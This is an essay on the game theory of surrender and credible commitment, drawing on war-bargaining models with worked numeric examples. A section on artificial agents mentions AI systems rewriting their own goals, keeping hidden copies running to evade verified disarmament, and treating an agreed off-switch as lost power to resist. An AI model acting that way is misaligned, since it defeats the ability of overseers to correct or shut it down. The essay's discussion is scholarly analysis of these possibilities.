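# When Artificial Agents Should Surrender, and What Makes Surrender Credible

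## What surrender is, and why both sides must be believed

Surrender, whether by soldiers or states, means ending resistance in a conflict and giving up some or all of the means to resume it. Political scientists and economists treat it as a bargaining problem in which two sides want the same thing, fighting over it harms both, and one side is less likely to win. They ask when that side should give in and, if it does, what lets either side rely on the result. Most of the literature is about war between states. A smaller, newer literature covers the same questions for artificial agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals and deal with other agents without a person deciding each move.

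A concession is less than a surrender. The side that concedes gives up part of what is in dispute to avoid or end fighting. A state that cedes a province but keeps its army has made a concession, and it surrenders if it hands over the army too. The terms of a surrender are whatever the winning side promises in return, and an unconditional surrender is one made without such promises. The losing side is the one with the worse chances if the fight goes on, even if it hasn't lost anything yet.

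Lawyers use the word "surrender" more narrowly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines it as a unilateral act in battle, in which soldiers put up their hands or raise a white flag to show that they mean to stop fighting. In that sense surrender is always unconditional, because nobody has agreed to anything. An agreement between the two sides is a capitulation. Outside the law, people use the two words more or less interchangeably, and surrender in the wide sense covers both the unilateral act and the agreement.

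A side that expects to win still has reason to make concessions for a surrender, because the losing side has something left that it could use or wreck. Paul Kecskemeti, who studied surrender for the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, described what the loser offers as "control over cohesive residual capabilities" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More About Strategic Surrender*). He had nuclear war in mind, where a side in ruins might have nothing left to hand over.

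At the end of the Casablanca conference in January 1943, Franklin Roosevelt announced that the Allies would seek unconditional surrender from the Axis powers. But Strachan (2026) argues in *How do wars end?* that all wars end with negotiation, even those that end in unconditional surrender. The defeated side settles when it expects to save more by stopping than by fighting on, and the victors settle because they also get more that way.

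### Two beliefs

For a surrender to work, the winner has to believe that the loser has really stopped fighting and isn't using the white flag to regroup, and the loser has to believe that the winner will keep its terms once nothing forces it to. A winner that suspects a trick keeps shooting, and so does a loser that expects a massacre. The fear of a massacre is an old one. Strachan recalls that when the Aegean island of Melos fell to Athens in 416 BC after a long siege, the Athenians killed the adult men and enslaved the women and children.

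The modern law of war is meant to support both beliefs. According to DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces, the statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to kill or wound a fighter who has laid down arms and surrendered. Those who accept a surrender are also protected, since the ICRC classes a feigned surrender as perfidy, which the law forbids. Buchan writes in *Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* that if armies could go on attacking people who gave up, nobody would have a reason to give up, and soldiers would fight to the death.

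Law gives each side some reason to believe the other, though a rather weak one between states. The more general notion is credibility, which Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, defines as whether one agent has reason to expect another to act as it says it will. Sincerity isn't enough, because a winning side may mean its terms today and prefer not to honour them next month. A promise or threat is credible when carrying it out will be in the speaker's interest at the time, or when the speaker will no longer have any choice.

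### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. If any deal is sure to hold, both would therefore do better to agree beforehand on whatever outcome the war would produce. In Fearon's example, two players are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both are better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

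*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a slightly different set-up, in which the victor takes a damaged prize. The whole prize is worth 1, and war destroys a fraction d of it. One side wins with probability p, and the winner takes what remains while the loser gets nothing. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) to that side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to its opponent. These values add up to 1 − d, so peace saves d, which the two sides can share.

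This gives the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. The first side wants at least p(1 − d), and the opponent will give up at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) = p(1 − d) + d. The gap is d whatever the odds, so a range exists whenever fighting destroys anything. Even a side with no chance of winning (p = 0) could get up to d, provided it can still make the other side fight for the prize.

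Most of what follows uses one example. Two sides dispute a prize worth 100. The losing side would win a war with probability 0.2, and war would destroy 20 of the prize's value. Fighting is therefore worth 0.2 × 80 = 16 to the losing side and 0.8 × 80 = 64 to the winning side. Any settlement that gives the losing side between 16 and 36 is better than war for both.

Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, can't be divided. Fearon thought that this could in principle explain some wars, though he doubted that it mattered much in practice. Powell argues that indivisibility explains nothing by itself, because the two sides could draw lots instead of fighting, with a 0.2 chance for one and 0.8 for the other. In the example, the lottery is worth 20 and 80 to them, while war is worth 16 and 64. He compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which is cheaper than a court case with the same odds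 but useless if the loser can ignore the ruling and sue anyway. That seems right, and the difficulty then is getting the loser to accept the result of the draw.

The argument assumes that both sides want to avoid the losses from fighting. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes two kinds of agent for which this fails. A spiteful agent values harm to its opponent, and an unforgiving one would rather punish forever than accept less than its preferred settlement. Clifton considers the pure forms quite unlikely. Milder versions are a more realistic worry, though they would still leave some settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, just fewer of them.

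### Disarming before the terms arrive

Surrender also depends on trust. Suppose the two sides in the example agree on 30 for the losing side and 70 for the winning side. Both do better than in a war. But the losing side usually has to disarm before it receives its share, and once it has disarmed, the winning side may be able to take all 100. If the losing side expects that, surrender is worth 0 to it and fighting is worth 16, so it fights. The winning side then expects 64 instead of 70, so its freedom to cheat leaves it 6 worse off.

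The losing side doesn't need to be certain that the promise will be kept, though. Suppose the winning side keeps it with probability q and otherwise takes everything. Surrender is then worth 30q, which exceeds 16 when q is above 16/30, or about 0.53. If the promise were 20, q would have to be above 0.8, and if it were 36, above about 0.44. A more generous promise therefore requires less trust, but it may also be less trustworthy, because the winning side gains more by breaking it.

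Accepting the deal gains the winning side only 6 over fighting, so it should tolerate only a small risk of a trick. If a feigned surrender would leave it with 40, for example, it should accept the deal only if it believes the surrender has more than a 0.8 chance of being real. In this case the stronger side needs more confidence than the weaker one, which may be surprising.

The losing side faces a commitment problem. A deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Powell traces several kinds of war to this problem and finds that, in each, bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly and by more than the surplus that peace creates. Surrender shifts power about as quickly as anything could. The winning side can secure 64 by force before the losing side disarms and 100 afterwards, a shift of 36, which is larger than the surplus of 20.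 The two sides may therefore fight even if both know all of this.

Game theorists test such promises with subgame perfection. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, and some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must also be an equilibrium from every later point in the game, so one finds it by working backwards from the end. In Clifton's illustration, a target refuses to give in to a threat because, once it has refused, carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off and could no longer change the target's choice. The promise in the running example fails in the same way. The winning side, facing a disarmed opponent, chooses between 70 and 100 and takes 100. The losing side foresees this and fights, because it expects 16 from fighting and 0 from disarming. If breaking its word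 reduced the winning side's payoff by more than 30, it would keep its promise and the losing side could safely disarm. People don't always play this way. Clifton mentions the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a split of some money and the other can refuse it and leave both with nothing. Players typically refuse unfair splits, even though they lose money by doing so.

Private information, which is whatever one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other doesn't, can prevent a deal even when everyone keeps promises. Suppose the losing side in the example has a hidden reserve and puts its chances at 0.5. It will want at least 40, but the winning side still puts those chances at 0.2 and will concede at most 36. Fearon explains why the losing side may not be able to fix this by revealing the reserve. Each side gains by appearing stronger than it is, so mere statements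 prove little, and showing the evidence may ruin its military use. Accepting a poor offer also reveals weakness and may bring a worse offer next (the ratchet effect). The winning side, for its part, has reason to gamble. Say it thinks there is a 60% chance that the losing side's odds are 0.2 and a 40% chance that they are 0.4. An offer of 32 satisfies either type and leaves the winning side 68 for sure. An offer of 16 satisfies only the weak type but is worth 69.6 to the winning side on average, so a rational winning side makes the low offer and accepts a 40% risk of war. Powell doubts that private information explains long wars, since each side tends to know the other rather well after a few years of fighting.

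### What may differ for artificial agents

This arithmetic applies whether or not the two sides are human, but artificial agents may be able to make themselves believed in different ways. Clifton expects machine intelligence to change agents' ability to make commitments, to modify themselves or create successors, and to model other agents.

The most obvious difference is that code is open to inspection, at least in principle. An opponent could read a program and work out what it will do after it has won, whereas nobody can read a general's intentions. Theorists study the ideal case as program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before acting. Real systems are some way from this. Clifton imagines two robots that play by pressing buttons. Each may have the other's source code and still not know whether that code controls the hand pressing the buttons. Today's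 AI systems also get their behaviour from training, so their plans aren't written in any line of code. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein counts this opacity among the reasons humans and AI systems might disagree about who would win a fight.

The gap between a stated rule and actual conduct is already a practical problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes owners who commit their agents to fair dealing, but whether the commitment holds depends on how the agent interprets it at run time. For instance, an agent may misreport how badly it needs a shared resource. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes a similar point about countries that might write respect for one another's sovereignty into their AI systems' guidelines. Training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, and proving to another country that a system has a given property still involves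 unsolved technical problems.

Copying could help with private information. Clifton suggests that two agents might make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have them send back only what the bargain requires. The losing side could then prove that its odds are 0.2 without revealing where its forces are. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can make disclosure depend on what the other side has committed to do. Without such a commitment, the problem of private information returns because, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) observes, parties can't credibly promise not to exploit information once they have it. Copying also makes disarmament harder to check, because an agent that hands over one copy of itself may have another running elsewhere.

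An agent that could rewrite its own goals could make itself prefer 70 with its word kept to 100 with its word broken, and its promise of 30 would then pass the backwards test. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that advanced AI systems might have a motive to do this, because it would make them better at promising and bargaining. They add that others would need to be able to observe the new goals, at least in part, and that the same ability would make an agent better at threatening.

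Two agents could also jointly build a successor, a new system whose goal is to carry out the treaty between them, and hand power over to it. Clifton gives three reasons why agents might fight despite such options. Redesigning oneself to be trustworthy may take time that a rival uses to get ahead. Agents may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can design a successor. And some facts about a very complex agent may take too much effort for anyone else to check.

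Power may also shift faster than it does between states. Goldstein argues that terms that suit both parties today may not suit the stronger one for long, because AI capabilities can jump suddenly and AI systems can improve AI systems. In his example, an AI system that agrees to an off-switch gives up part of its power to resist whatever comes next, so the agreement itself changes the odds it was based on.

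## The view that an agent should concede once the terms beat fighting

The simplest advice to a losing side is to compare the terms on offer with what it can expect from fighting on, and to give in as soon as the terms are better. Its past losses don't count because they are sunk, meaning that no later choice can recover them. An army that has lost ten thousand soldiers outside a town should consider only what the town is worth and how many more it would lose taking it. In the running example, fighting is worth 16 to the losing side, so it should accept any offer above 16 that it trusts. If its prospects haven't changed, this applies as much after three years of war as on the first day.

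This rule is hard to fault. A side that turns down terms worth 20 to fight for an expected 16 is making a mistake, unless it cares about something those numbers leave out, such as honour or how future opponents will treat it. In that case, the numbers should include those things.

Continuing to fight for a while can be worth more than fighting to the finish, because the winning side may improve its offer. Suppose it offers 20 now, and another month of war would reduce the losing side's payoff by 2. After that month, the winning side is equally likely to offer 30 or to offer 20 again. Waiting a month is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 23, so the losing side should refuse the 20, even though it is more than the 16 expected from fighting to the finish. The losing side has to compare the terms with its best way of continuing, which is harder to work out because the other side is doing the same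 calculation.

### Learning by fighting

If both sides follow the rule, it isn't obvious why they would ever fight. Terms that both prefer to fighting exist before the war, and the losing side could concede then. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how scholars have moved since the mid-1990s from seeing war as states seeking victory to seeing it as a failure of bargaining. Wagner (2000) treats fighting as part of the bargaining rather than an alternative to it. The sides fight because they disagree about how the war would go, and they settle once the fighting has brought their estimates close enough together.

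Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, models this as a war over a row of military objectives. The sides take turns making offers, and each refusal leads to a battle over one objective. One side doesn't know whether its opponent is weak, moderately strong or strong. The uninformed side can learn from the battles, which nobody can fake, and from the opponent's offers and refusals, which the opponent chooses while considering what they will reveal.

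The winning side learns little from a single battle. Suppose it thinks the losing side is equally likely to be a stronger type that wins half its battles or a weaker type that wins a quarter. If the losing side wins the next battle, the probability that it is the stronger type rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and if it loses, the probability falls to 0.4. A refused offer can reveal far more. If the weaker type would certainly have accepted, one refusal proves that the losing side is the stronger type. Slantchev therefore thinks Wagner puts too much weight on battles. They still matter in this account, because a weak side would lose nothing by refusing offers if refusing didn't mean more fighting.

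In Slantchev's original solution, the uninformed side first makes an offer that only a weak opponent accepts. A moderately strong opponent then makes an acceptable counteroffer, while a strong one deliberately demands too much and gets better terms a round later. Slantchev (2006), a correction under the same title, fixed an error in the proof about what the uninformed side would believe after seeing the counteroffer. In the corrected version, if the players are patient enough, the moderately strong opponent also makes an unacceptable demand and waits for the next offer. Offers still reveal the opponent's strength, but they do so later when the opponent is patient.

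Slantchev's principle of convergence is that fighting loses its use once the two sides can learn nothing more from it. The losing side can settle without believing it will be defeated, once both sides put its chances at about 0.2, which they may do long before anyone can see who will win. The same reasoning explains why a plainly weaker state might start a war. If its opponent slightly overestimates it, the weaker state can benefit from a short war followed by a settlement. Such uncertainty helps weak sides and hurts strong ones, which have to fight to prove their strength.

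How fast the estimates converge depends on when each side can make offers and on what it doesn't know. In *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (Langlois and Langlois 2011), both sides can make offers whenever they like instead of taking turns. The rivals then hold extreme positions for much of the war instead of conceding gradually, each hoping that the other will give in, even though both keep learning. In *Slow to Learn*, convergence also fails if one side doesn't know how much the other wants to conquer it.

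What the private information is about matters even more. In *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, Fearon and Jin (2021) study a government that makes offers to a rebel group while fighting it. If the government is unsure only of how much the rebels mind the costs of war, the war ends almost at once. The government can't keep itself from improving a refused offer. The rebels know this and wait, so the government soon offers enough to satisfy the toughest group. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, a name first used for the same problem in buying and selling. In the paper's example, when the government makes one offer a month, wars last under two months on average and three months at most. With one offer a day, they last at most three days.

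Uncertainty about strength lasts longer, because it also affects what the war is worth to the side making the offers. In the running example, a losing side with a hidden reserve needs at least 40, but the winning side should concede at most 36 to an opponent without one. If the winning side offers 40 and a weak opponent accepts, it has conceded more than peace was worth to it, so it has reason to raise its offer slowly. Fearon and Jin find that even a tiny difference in strength (a strong group has a 51% chance of prevailing if the war ends in a military victory, a weak one 49%) raises the average war to 4.4 months and the maximum to nine. When the government is unsure whether it can crush the rebels, the average rises to more than a year. In the longest case they report, the average is 3.4 years and the maximum is 8.7. All of these figures assume that both sides carry out any deal they accept.

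According to Fearon and Jin, Powell had found a similar split in a 2004 article on bargaining and learning while fighting. When the uncertainty was about costs, the two sides settled before the first battle if they had time for enough offers, but uncertainty about military prospects could mean they had to fight at least one battle.

### The war of attrition

Learning can't explain a contest in which both sides already know everything. Game theorists study such contests as wars of attrition, where each side suffers losses in every period it stays in and the first to quit forfeits the prize. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) gives price wars, boycotts and the Western Front of the First World War as examples.

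Suppose the prize is worth V and each side loses c per period while it stays in the contest. If the opponent quits at a rate h, a side that stays in for a short time dt loses c·dt and wins V with probability h·dt. It should stay if hV is greater than c and quit now if hV is less than c. A drawn-out contest in which either side might quit at any moment is therefore possible only if hV = c, which means h = c/V.

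With V = 100 and c = 5, each side quits at a rate of 0.05 per period. The war ends when either side quits, at a combined rate of 0.1, so it lasts ten periods on average. Each side spends an average of 50 for an even chance of winning 100, so its expected gain is zero, and the two sides together spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize. There is a 14% chance that the war lasts more than 20 periods, in which case each side spends more than the prize is worth.

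Neither side ever breaks the rule about sunk costs. After 20 periods the 100 is gone whatever happens, and the next period is exactly like the first. Staying in and quitting are both worth zero, so the rule doesn't favor either. The game also has equilibria in which one side quits immediately because it expects the other never to, and the rule doesn't determine which side that should be.

The result is odder still when the sides have unequal costs, because the side with the higher costs is more likely to win. Suppose one side's cost is 5 per period and the other's is 10. Each side's rate of quitting has to make its opponent indifferent, so it depends on the opponent's cost. The side with the lower cost quits at a rate of 10/100 = 0.10, and the side with the higher cost quits at 5/100 = 0.05, so the higher-cost side wins two times out of three. In general, with equal prizes, side i wins with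 probability cᵢ/(cᵢ + cⱼ), so a side whose costs were far higher than its opponent's would almost always win. If the prizes differ too, the side with the higher ratio of cost to prize has the advantage. Gieczewski calls the prediction implausible, and it surely is as an account of real wars.

### When fortunes change

Gieczewski removes the oddity by letting the costs of fighting change during the war. They depend on a state that both sides can observe and that moves at random, raising one side's costs as it lowers the other's. The game then has essentially one equilibrium, in which both sides fight, and strictly prefer to, while the state is in a middle range called the disputed region. When the state leaves that region, the disadvantaged side surrenders.

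Take a prize of 100 again, and let the two sides' costs be 5 + s and 5 − s per period, where the state s starts at 0 and moves with a variance of 1 per period, favouring neither side. If the sides don't discount the future, Gieczewski's formulas put the edges of the disputed region at about −2.1 and 2.1. For the first side, the war then looks like this:

| State s | Cost per period | Chance of winning | Value of fighting on |
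|---|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 2.9 | 1 (the opponent surrenders) | 100 |
| −1 | 4 | 0.74 | 58 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 28 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.26 | 8 |
| 2.1 | 7.1 | 0 (it surrenders) | 0 |

Here the rule implies that the first side should refuse a one-off offer of 20 at the start, when fighting is worth 28, but accept it when the state reaches 1 and fighting is worth 8. The first side's costs rise only from 5 to 6 in between, but its prospects fall much faster because it is now close to its surrender point and the opponent is far from its own. The war lasts 4.4 periods on average, compared with ten in the fixed version, and the two sides spend a total of 44 instead of 100.

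In Gieczewski's model, a side whose costs rise is less likely to win. If the state hardly moves and the costs differ, the weaker side surrenders immediately. The model assumes that an advantage doesn't tend to fade by itself, and that a side gains from fighting when the state is favourable enough. Gieczewski concedes that the second assumption is less plausible for an army besieging a city, but gets much the same result if an extreme enough state forces one side to give up.

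The model also covers cases where one side concedes something without getting a promise in return. A besieged city can throw some of its wealth over the walls, but the army can't bind itself to leave once it has the wealth. The gift helps the city only if it reduces the army's reason to fight by more than it reduces the city's own. If both sides value every part of the prize equally, as with a pot of money, Gieczewski finds that the city should concede nothing. If both want the wealth but only the city values its citizens' lives, it should either concede nothing or give just enough to make the army leave at once. In other cases, the best concession may reduce the fighting without ending it.

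### Imitating the stubborn

Every side discussed so far would concede at some point. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) consider a small chance that a bargainer never will. A stubborn bargainer in their model demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A rational one can make the same demand and hope to pass for stubborn. If it does anything else, it reveals that it is rational, and in equilibrium it then concedes immediately.

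Suppose two sides each demand 60 of a prize of 100, and each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, meaning it will never give in. Whoever gives in gets 40. Both sides discount the future at 5% per period, so a side that waits one more period loses 5% of 40, or 2, but gains 20 if its opponent gives in. It is therefore indifferent between waiting and giving in when its opponent gives in at a rate of 2/20 = 0.1 per period. If both sides concede at that rate, the contest lasts about five periods on average, and each side's expected gain is 40, no more than if it had given in at the start. They could have had 50 each by splitting the prize immediately. If neither has given in after 46 periods, both must be stubborn, and they never agree.

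The more impatient side tends to give in first. Suppose side A still discounts at 5% but side B now discounts at 10%. B loses twice as much by waiting, so A has to concede twice as fast, at 0.2 per period, to keep B willing to wait. Only rational bargainers concede, so both sides look more stubborn the longer they hold out, and A's reputation grows faster because a rational A would concede sooner. If each side initially sees a 1% chance that the other is stubborn, B would be sure about A after 23 periods, while A would need 46 periods to be sure about B.

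That can't be an equilibrium. Once B was sure that A was stubborn, a rational B would give in, and A would foresee this and stop conceding shortly before. Both reputations therefore have to reach certainty at the same moment. B's reputation can catch up only if B is likely to give in at the start, because holding out is then strong evidence that it's stubborn. The formula in Levin's lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006) gives the chance that B gives in immediately as 1 − 0.01 × 0.01^(−1/2) = 0.9. A rational A can therefore expect 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58, and B can expect 40.

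A side is also more likely to give in first if others think it less likely to be stubborn, or if it demands more. For example, if A raised its demand from 60 to 80, B would get only 20 for giving in and would lose less by waiting. The two rates of concession would then be equal, B would no longer give in at the start, and A's expected gain would drop from 58 to 40. Abreu and Gul also show that delay disappears as the chance of stubbornness goes to zero. In that limit, if there are enough different stubborn demands to imitate, each side's share is inversely proportional to its discount rate, which would give A two thirds and B one third.

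People seem to bargain in this way. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in a laboratory experiment and found that subjects imitated the stubborn types the experimenters had introduced, broadly as the theory predicts.

A rational bargainer in the model always concedes once the terms beat fighting, but it does well only if its opponent isn't sure that it will. This is awkward for the view that agents should follow that rule. Gieczewski points out that in the extreme case, where one side might be stubborn, however unlikely that is, and the other certainly isn't, the second has to surrender immediately. An agent that everyone knows to follow the rule can therefore expect its opponents to demand as much as the rule allows.

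### When learning makes a side fight harder

Powell objects to the learning answer. If ignorance keeps wars going, two sides that learn more about each other should come closer to a settlement, but sometimes they fight harder. Powell's main case is Britain before the Second World War. In the 1930s Britain and France were unsure what Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more confident about his aims and more willing to fight. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote to the prime minister that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

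One could reply that Germany was the side that lacked information. Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler might reasonably have expected it to back down over Poland. Powell accepts that this fits 1939, but finds it much harder to attribute Germany's plans for an air offensive and invasion in the summer of 1940 to doubts about British resolve.

Britain's decision is consistent with the rule, since Britain fought because it thought that no terms it could get were better than fighting. In the standard models, however, a fully informed state never thinks this. War destroys part of the prize, so there is always some concession that would leave the state better off than fighting, even if it has to be a large one. Britain must therefore have been worried about something other than the size of the concession, most likely what Hitler would do after receiving it. Fully informed states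 may also fight for other reasons. In *The Power to Hurt*, Slantchev (2003) finds that two such states may fight even when a peaceful equilibrium is available and fighting harms them both.

Powell's later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, suggests how the two accounts might fit together. Opponents that a state can satisfy accept its offers early, so those conflicts are short. Long conflicts happen when a state becomes confident that it faces an opponent it can't or won't satisfy. If that's right, the learning answer explains many wars but not the longest. Data on how long wars last give this view some support.

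Powell reports that the 78 wars between states fought from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average. Thirteen (17%) lasted at least three years, and six lasted at least five. Civil wars are much longer. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 (almost a third) lasted at least ten. In a later chapter, Powell cites the same study by Fearon but puts the share that lasted a decade at a quarter, and adds that a tenth lasted more than 25 years.

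In Fearon and Jin's model, uncertainty about strength can easily account for an average war length of 15 months. It can't account for a war of 25 years, at least with the values they try, because the longest possible war with those values lasts less than nine years. Powell quotes Fearon on Sri Lanka, where both sides kept fighting in the hope that luck and effort would bring victory, and where it's hard to imagine that either still had secret reasons for optimism.

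Leaders may be worse at learning than the models assume. Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* discusses an older explanation by the historian Geoffrey Blainey, in which each side is too optimistic about its chances and only fighting corrects this. Each side then thinks that its own offers are serious and the other's are not. Fully rational sides would learn from those offers and settle quickly, so a long war of this kind requires at least one side to reason badly. That could well happen in some wars, but it seems less likely to keep one going for 25 years, with so much evidence coming in. Powell doesn't claim to have proved that private information can't cause long conflicts, since it does cause long delays in some bargaining models. He describes the turn towards commitment problems as a research "bet" based on limited evidence.

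## The view that fighting on is rational when the winner cannot be held to its terms

A side that plans to concede once the terms are better than fighting must also consider whether the winner will keep them. In the running example, fighting on is rational if the losing side thinks the chance that the winner will keep a promise of 30 is less than about half. Winning sides can reason the same way. Fearon thinks the Allies made no serious offers after January 1943 largely because they didn't believe a deal with Hitler would hold.

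The winner may break its word because the concession has made it stronger, or because the loser has shown that it would settle for less. The first problem causes fewer wars than one might expect.

### Concessions that pay for the next demand

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that two rational sides may never fight over territory that strengthens whoever holds it, even if one of them ends up with nothing. It might seem that the losing side should resist the first demand, while it still can, because an opponent that gains a province also gains its factories and recruits and can demand the next one from a stronger position. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967 as prizes that were also sources of military power.

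Suppose a territory yields 100 a year, of which the losing side holds 40. Both sides value each year's income at 0.9 of the previous year's, so the whole territory is worth 1,000 today. A war would cost each side 100, and the winner would take everything. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, so every concession makes a later war harder to win. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 100 = 300 to the losing side.

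Each year the winning side demands just enough to leave the losing side indifferent between giving way and fighting. In the first year it demands 1. The losing side keeps 39, and fighting next year would be worth 0.39 × 1,000 − 100 = 290. Giving way is therefore worth 39 + 0.9 × 290 = 300, the same as fighting now. The winning side keeps demanding 1 a year for thirty years. By then the losing side holds 10 and fighting is worth nothing to it, so the winning side takes the rest. Discounted to the first year, the losing side's income over the whole period is 300, so although it ends with nothing, it would have done no better by fighting at the start.

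This is less reassuring than it looks, because with a discount factor of 0.9, income thirty years away counts for about 4% of its value, so the losing side gives little weight to its own disappearance. A state that values survival for its own sake would resist much earlier. However, a concession doesn't always make the other side more aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, cite Beviá and Corchón for the point that a side that has received a concession has more to lose in a war and less to gain, which may outweigh its better odds of winning.

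Fearon's result also depends on small concessions having small effects. Suppose the losing side holds half the territory but has only a 0.3 chance of winning a war. Fighting is worth 200 to the losing side and 600 to the winning side. The winning side's half is worth only 500, so it will fight unless it gets more. Both sides would do better under a permanent deal that left the losing side with between 20 and 40 a year. But the land the losing side would have to give up contains a mountain pass, and without the pass it has no chance of winning.

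Once the winning side holds the pass, it can get 900 by force, so it will never leave the losing side more than 100 in total. Even if the winning side handed over the territory's entire income for this year, the losing side could count on no more than 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190. The losing side fights because fighting is worth 200 to it. The two sides could try to bargain over the pass itself, say by agreeing that neither will fortify it, but something has to hold them to that agreement.

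Powell states the general condition. Let B be the value of everything in dispute, M₁ and M₂ what the two sides can get by force today, and M₁′ what the rising side will be able to get by force in the next period. With a discount factor of δ, war is certain if

δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side is how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is the surplus from peace. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 900 − 600 = 210 and the surplus is 1,000 − 800 = 200. The shift has to be fast as well as large, because if the same change took ten years, the losing side could give up a little at a time, as in the first example.

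The size of the jump needed to cause war depends on what war costs. In Fearon's model, any jump leads to war if the sides are patient enough, because a one-off cost is trivial compared with an endless stream of income. This result would matter a great deal if it held generally, since rivers and mountain ranges are so common, but Powell shows that it depends on treating the cost of war as a one-off. If war instead destroys a fraction d of the income permanently, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d). In the running example, war destroys a fifth of the prize, so a concession would have to raise the winning side's chances by 25 percentage points. Those chances are already 80% and can rise by only 20 points, so by this measure no loss of ground could make war certain. Disarmament is more dangerous than giving up ground because it spares the winning side both the cost of fighting and the risk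 of losing.

Leaders may also refuse terms that would be good for their country. Powell considers a state with two factions, where war might help the ruling faction stay in power. Suppose whichever faction holds power takes 90% of what the state has and the other gets 10%. The losing side's ruling faction has a 0.3 chance of keeping power if it settles and a 0.9 chance if it fights and wins. Fighting is worth 16 × 0.82 = 13.1 to that faction, and a settlement of x is worth 0.34x. It will refuse anything below 38.6, but the winning side will concede at most 36. Both factions would gain if the rival faction promised to compensate the ruling one for settling and kept its word, but nothing would force the rival to keep that promise once it was in power.

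### The ratchet effect

A concession can hurt the losing side even if no territory changes hands, because it reveals that side's weakness. Economists first studied this ratchet effect in buying and renting. A tenant who agrees to a high rent shows that he can afford it, so he should expect at least as high a rent next year. Tenants therefore hide what they can pay, and the landlord may do best to offer a rent low enough for everyone. A government at war can also find out how strong the other side is by fighting it.

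In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon models a government facing a rebel group that may be strong or weak. Only the rebels know which they are. In each period, the government offers them a share of its revenue. If they accept, they receive that share for the period, but the government can offer less in the next. If they refuse, the two sides fight for the period, and the rebels have an income of r. A strong group always survives the fighting. A weak group survives each period of it with probability β, and if it doesn't survive, the government keeps all the revenue from then on.

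Let β be 0.8 and the discount factor 0.9. If the government knew the group was strong, it would pay r per period, because the group could get that much by fighting forever. If it knew the group was weak, it would pay only 0.36r, because a weak group that keeps fighting will eventually be gone.

Suppose the government makes an offer x that it hopes only a weak group will accept. A weak group that accepts gets x once and 0.36r in every later period, which is worth x + 3.21r. If it refuses, the government believes it is strong. The group then gets r from one period of fighting and, if it survives, r from the government in every period afterwards. Refusing is therefore worth r + 0.8 × 9r = 8.2r, so the weak group will accept only if x is at least 4.99r.

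An offer that large would also attract a strong group, which could take the money and go back to war in the next period. That would be worth x + 9r to it, compared with 10r for refusing, so it turns the offer down only if x is at most r. No offer can be both at least 4.99r and at most r. In general, the two requirements are

x ≥ r[1 + βδ/(1 − δ) − δ/(1 − βδ)] and x ≤ r,

and they conflict whenever δ is greater than 1/(1 + β), which is 0.56 here.

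A government that could bind itself would not have this problem. If it promised 0.82r per period permanently, a weak group would accept, since that is worth the same 8.2r as passing for strong, while a strong group would refuse. A single payment of r would also be enough if something, such as an outside guarantor, kept a weak group's later income at 0.8r instead of 0.36r. A rebel group that could bind the government before revealing its strength would also avoid the problem.

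Without a binding promise, the government can pay r to either type or fight to find out which it faces. Suppose its revenue is 100 in peacetime, and each period of war gives the government 60 and the rebels 20. Fearon's formula implies that the government should fight if it thinks the chance that the rebels are weak is above 0.56. If its initial estimate is 0.8, it makes no serious offer for six periods. The estimate falls each period the rebels survive, reaching 0.51 after the sixth, so the government offers 20 and the war ends. It has a 59% chance of destroying the group before then.

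A weak group has a 74% chance of being destroyed during those six periods, but fighting is still rational. Holding out is worth 4.47r to it on average, while accepting r, the largest offer that a strong group would refuse, would be worth 4.21r. The weak group gambles on reaching the settlement meant for strong ones because accepting the offer would bring only a brief payment, followed by terms no better than war.

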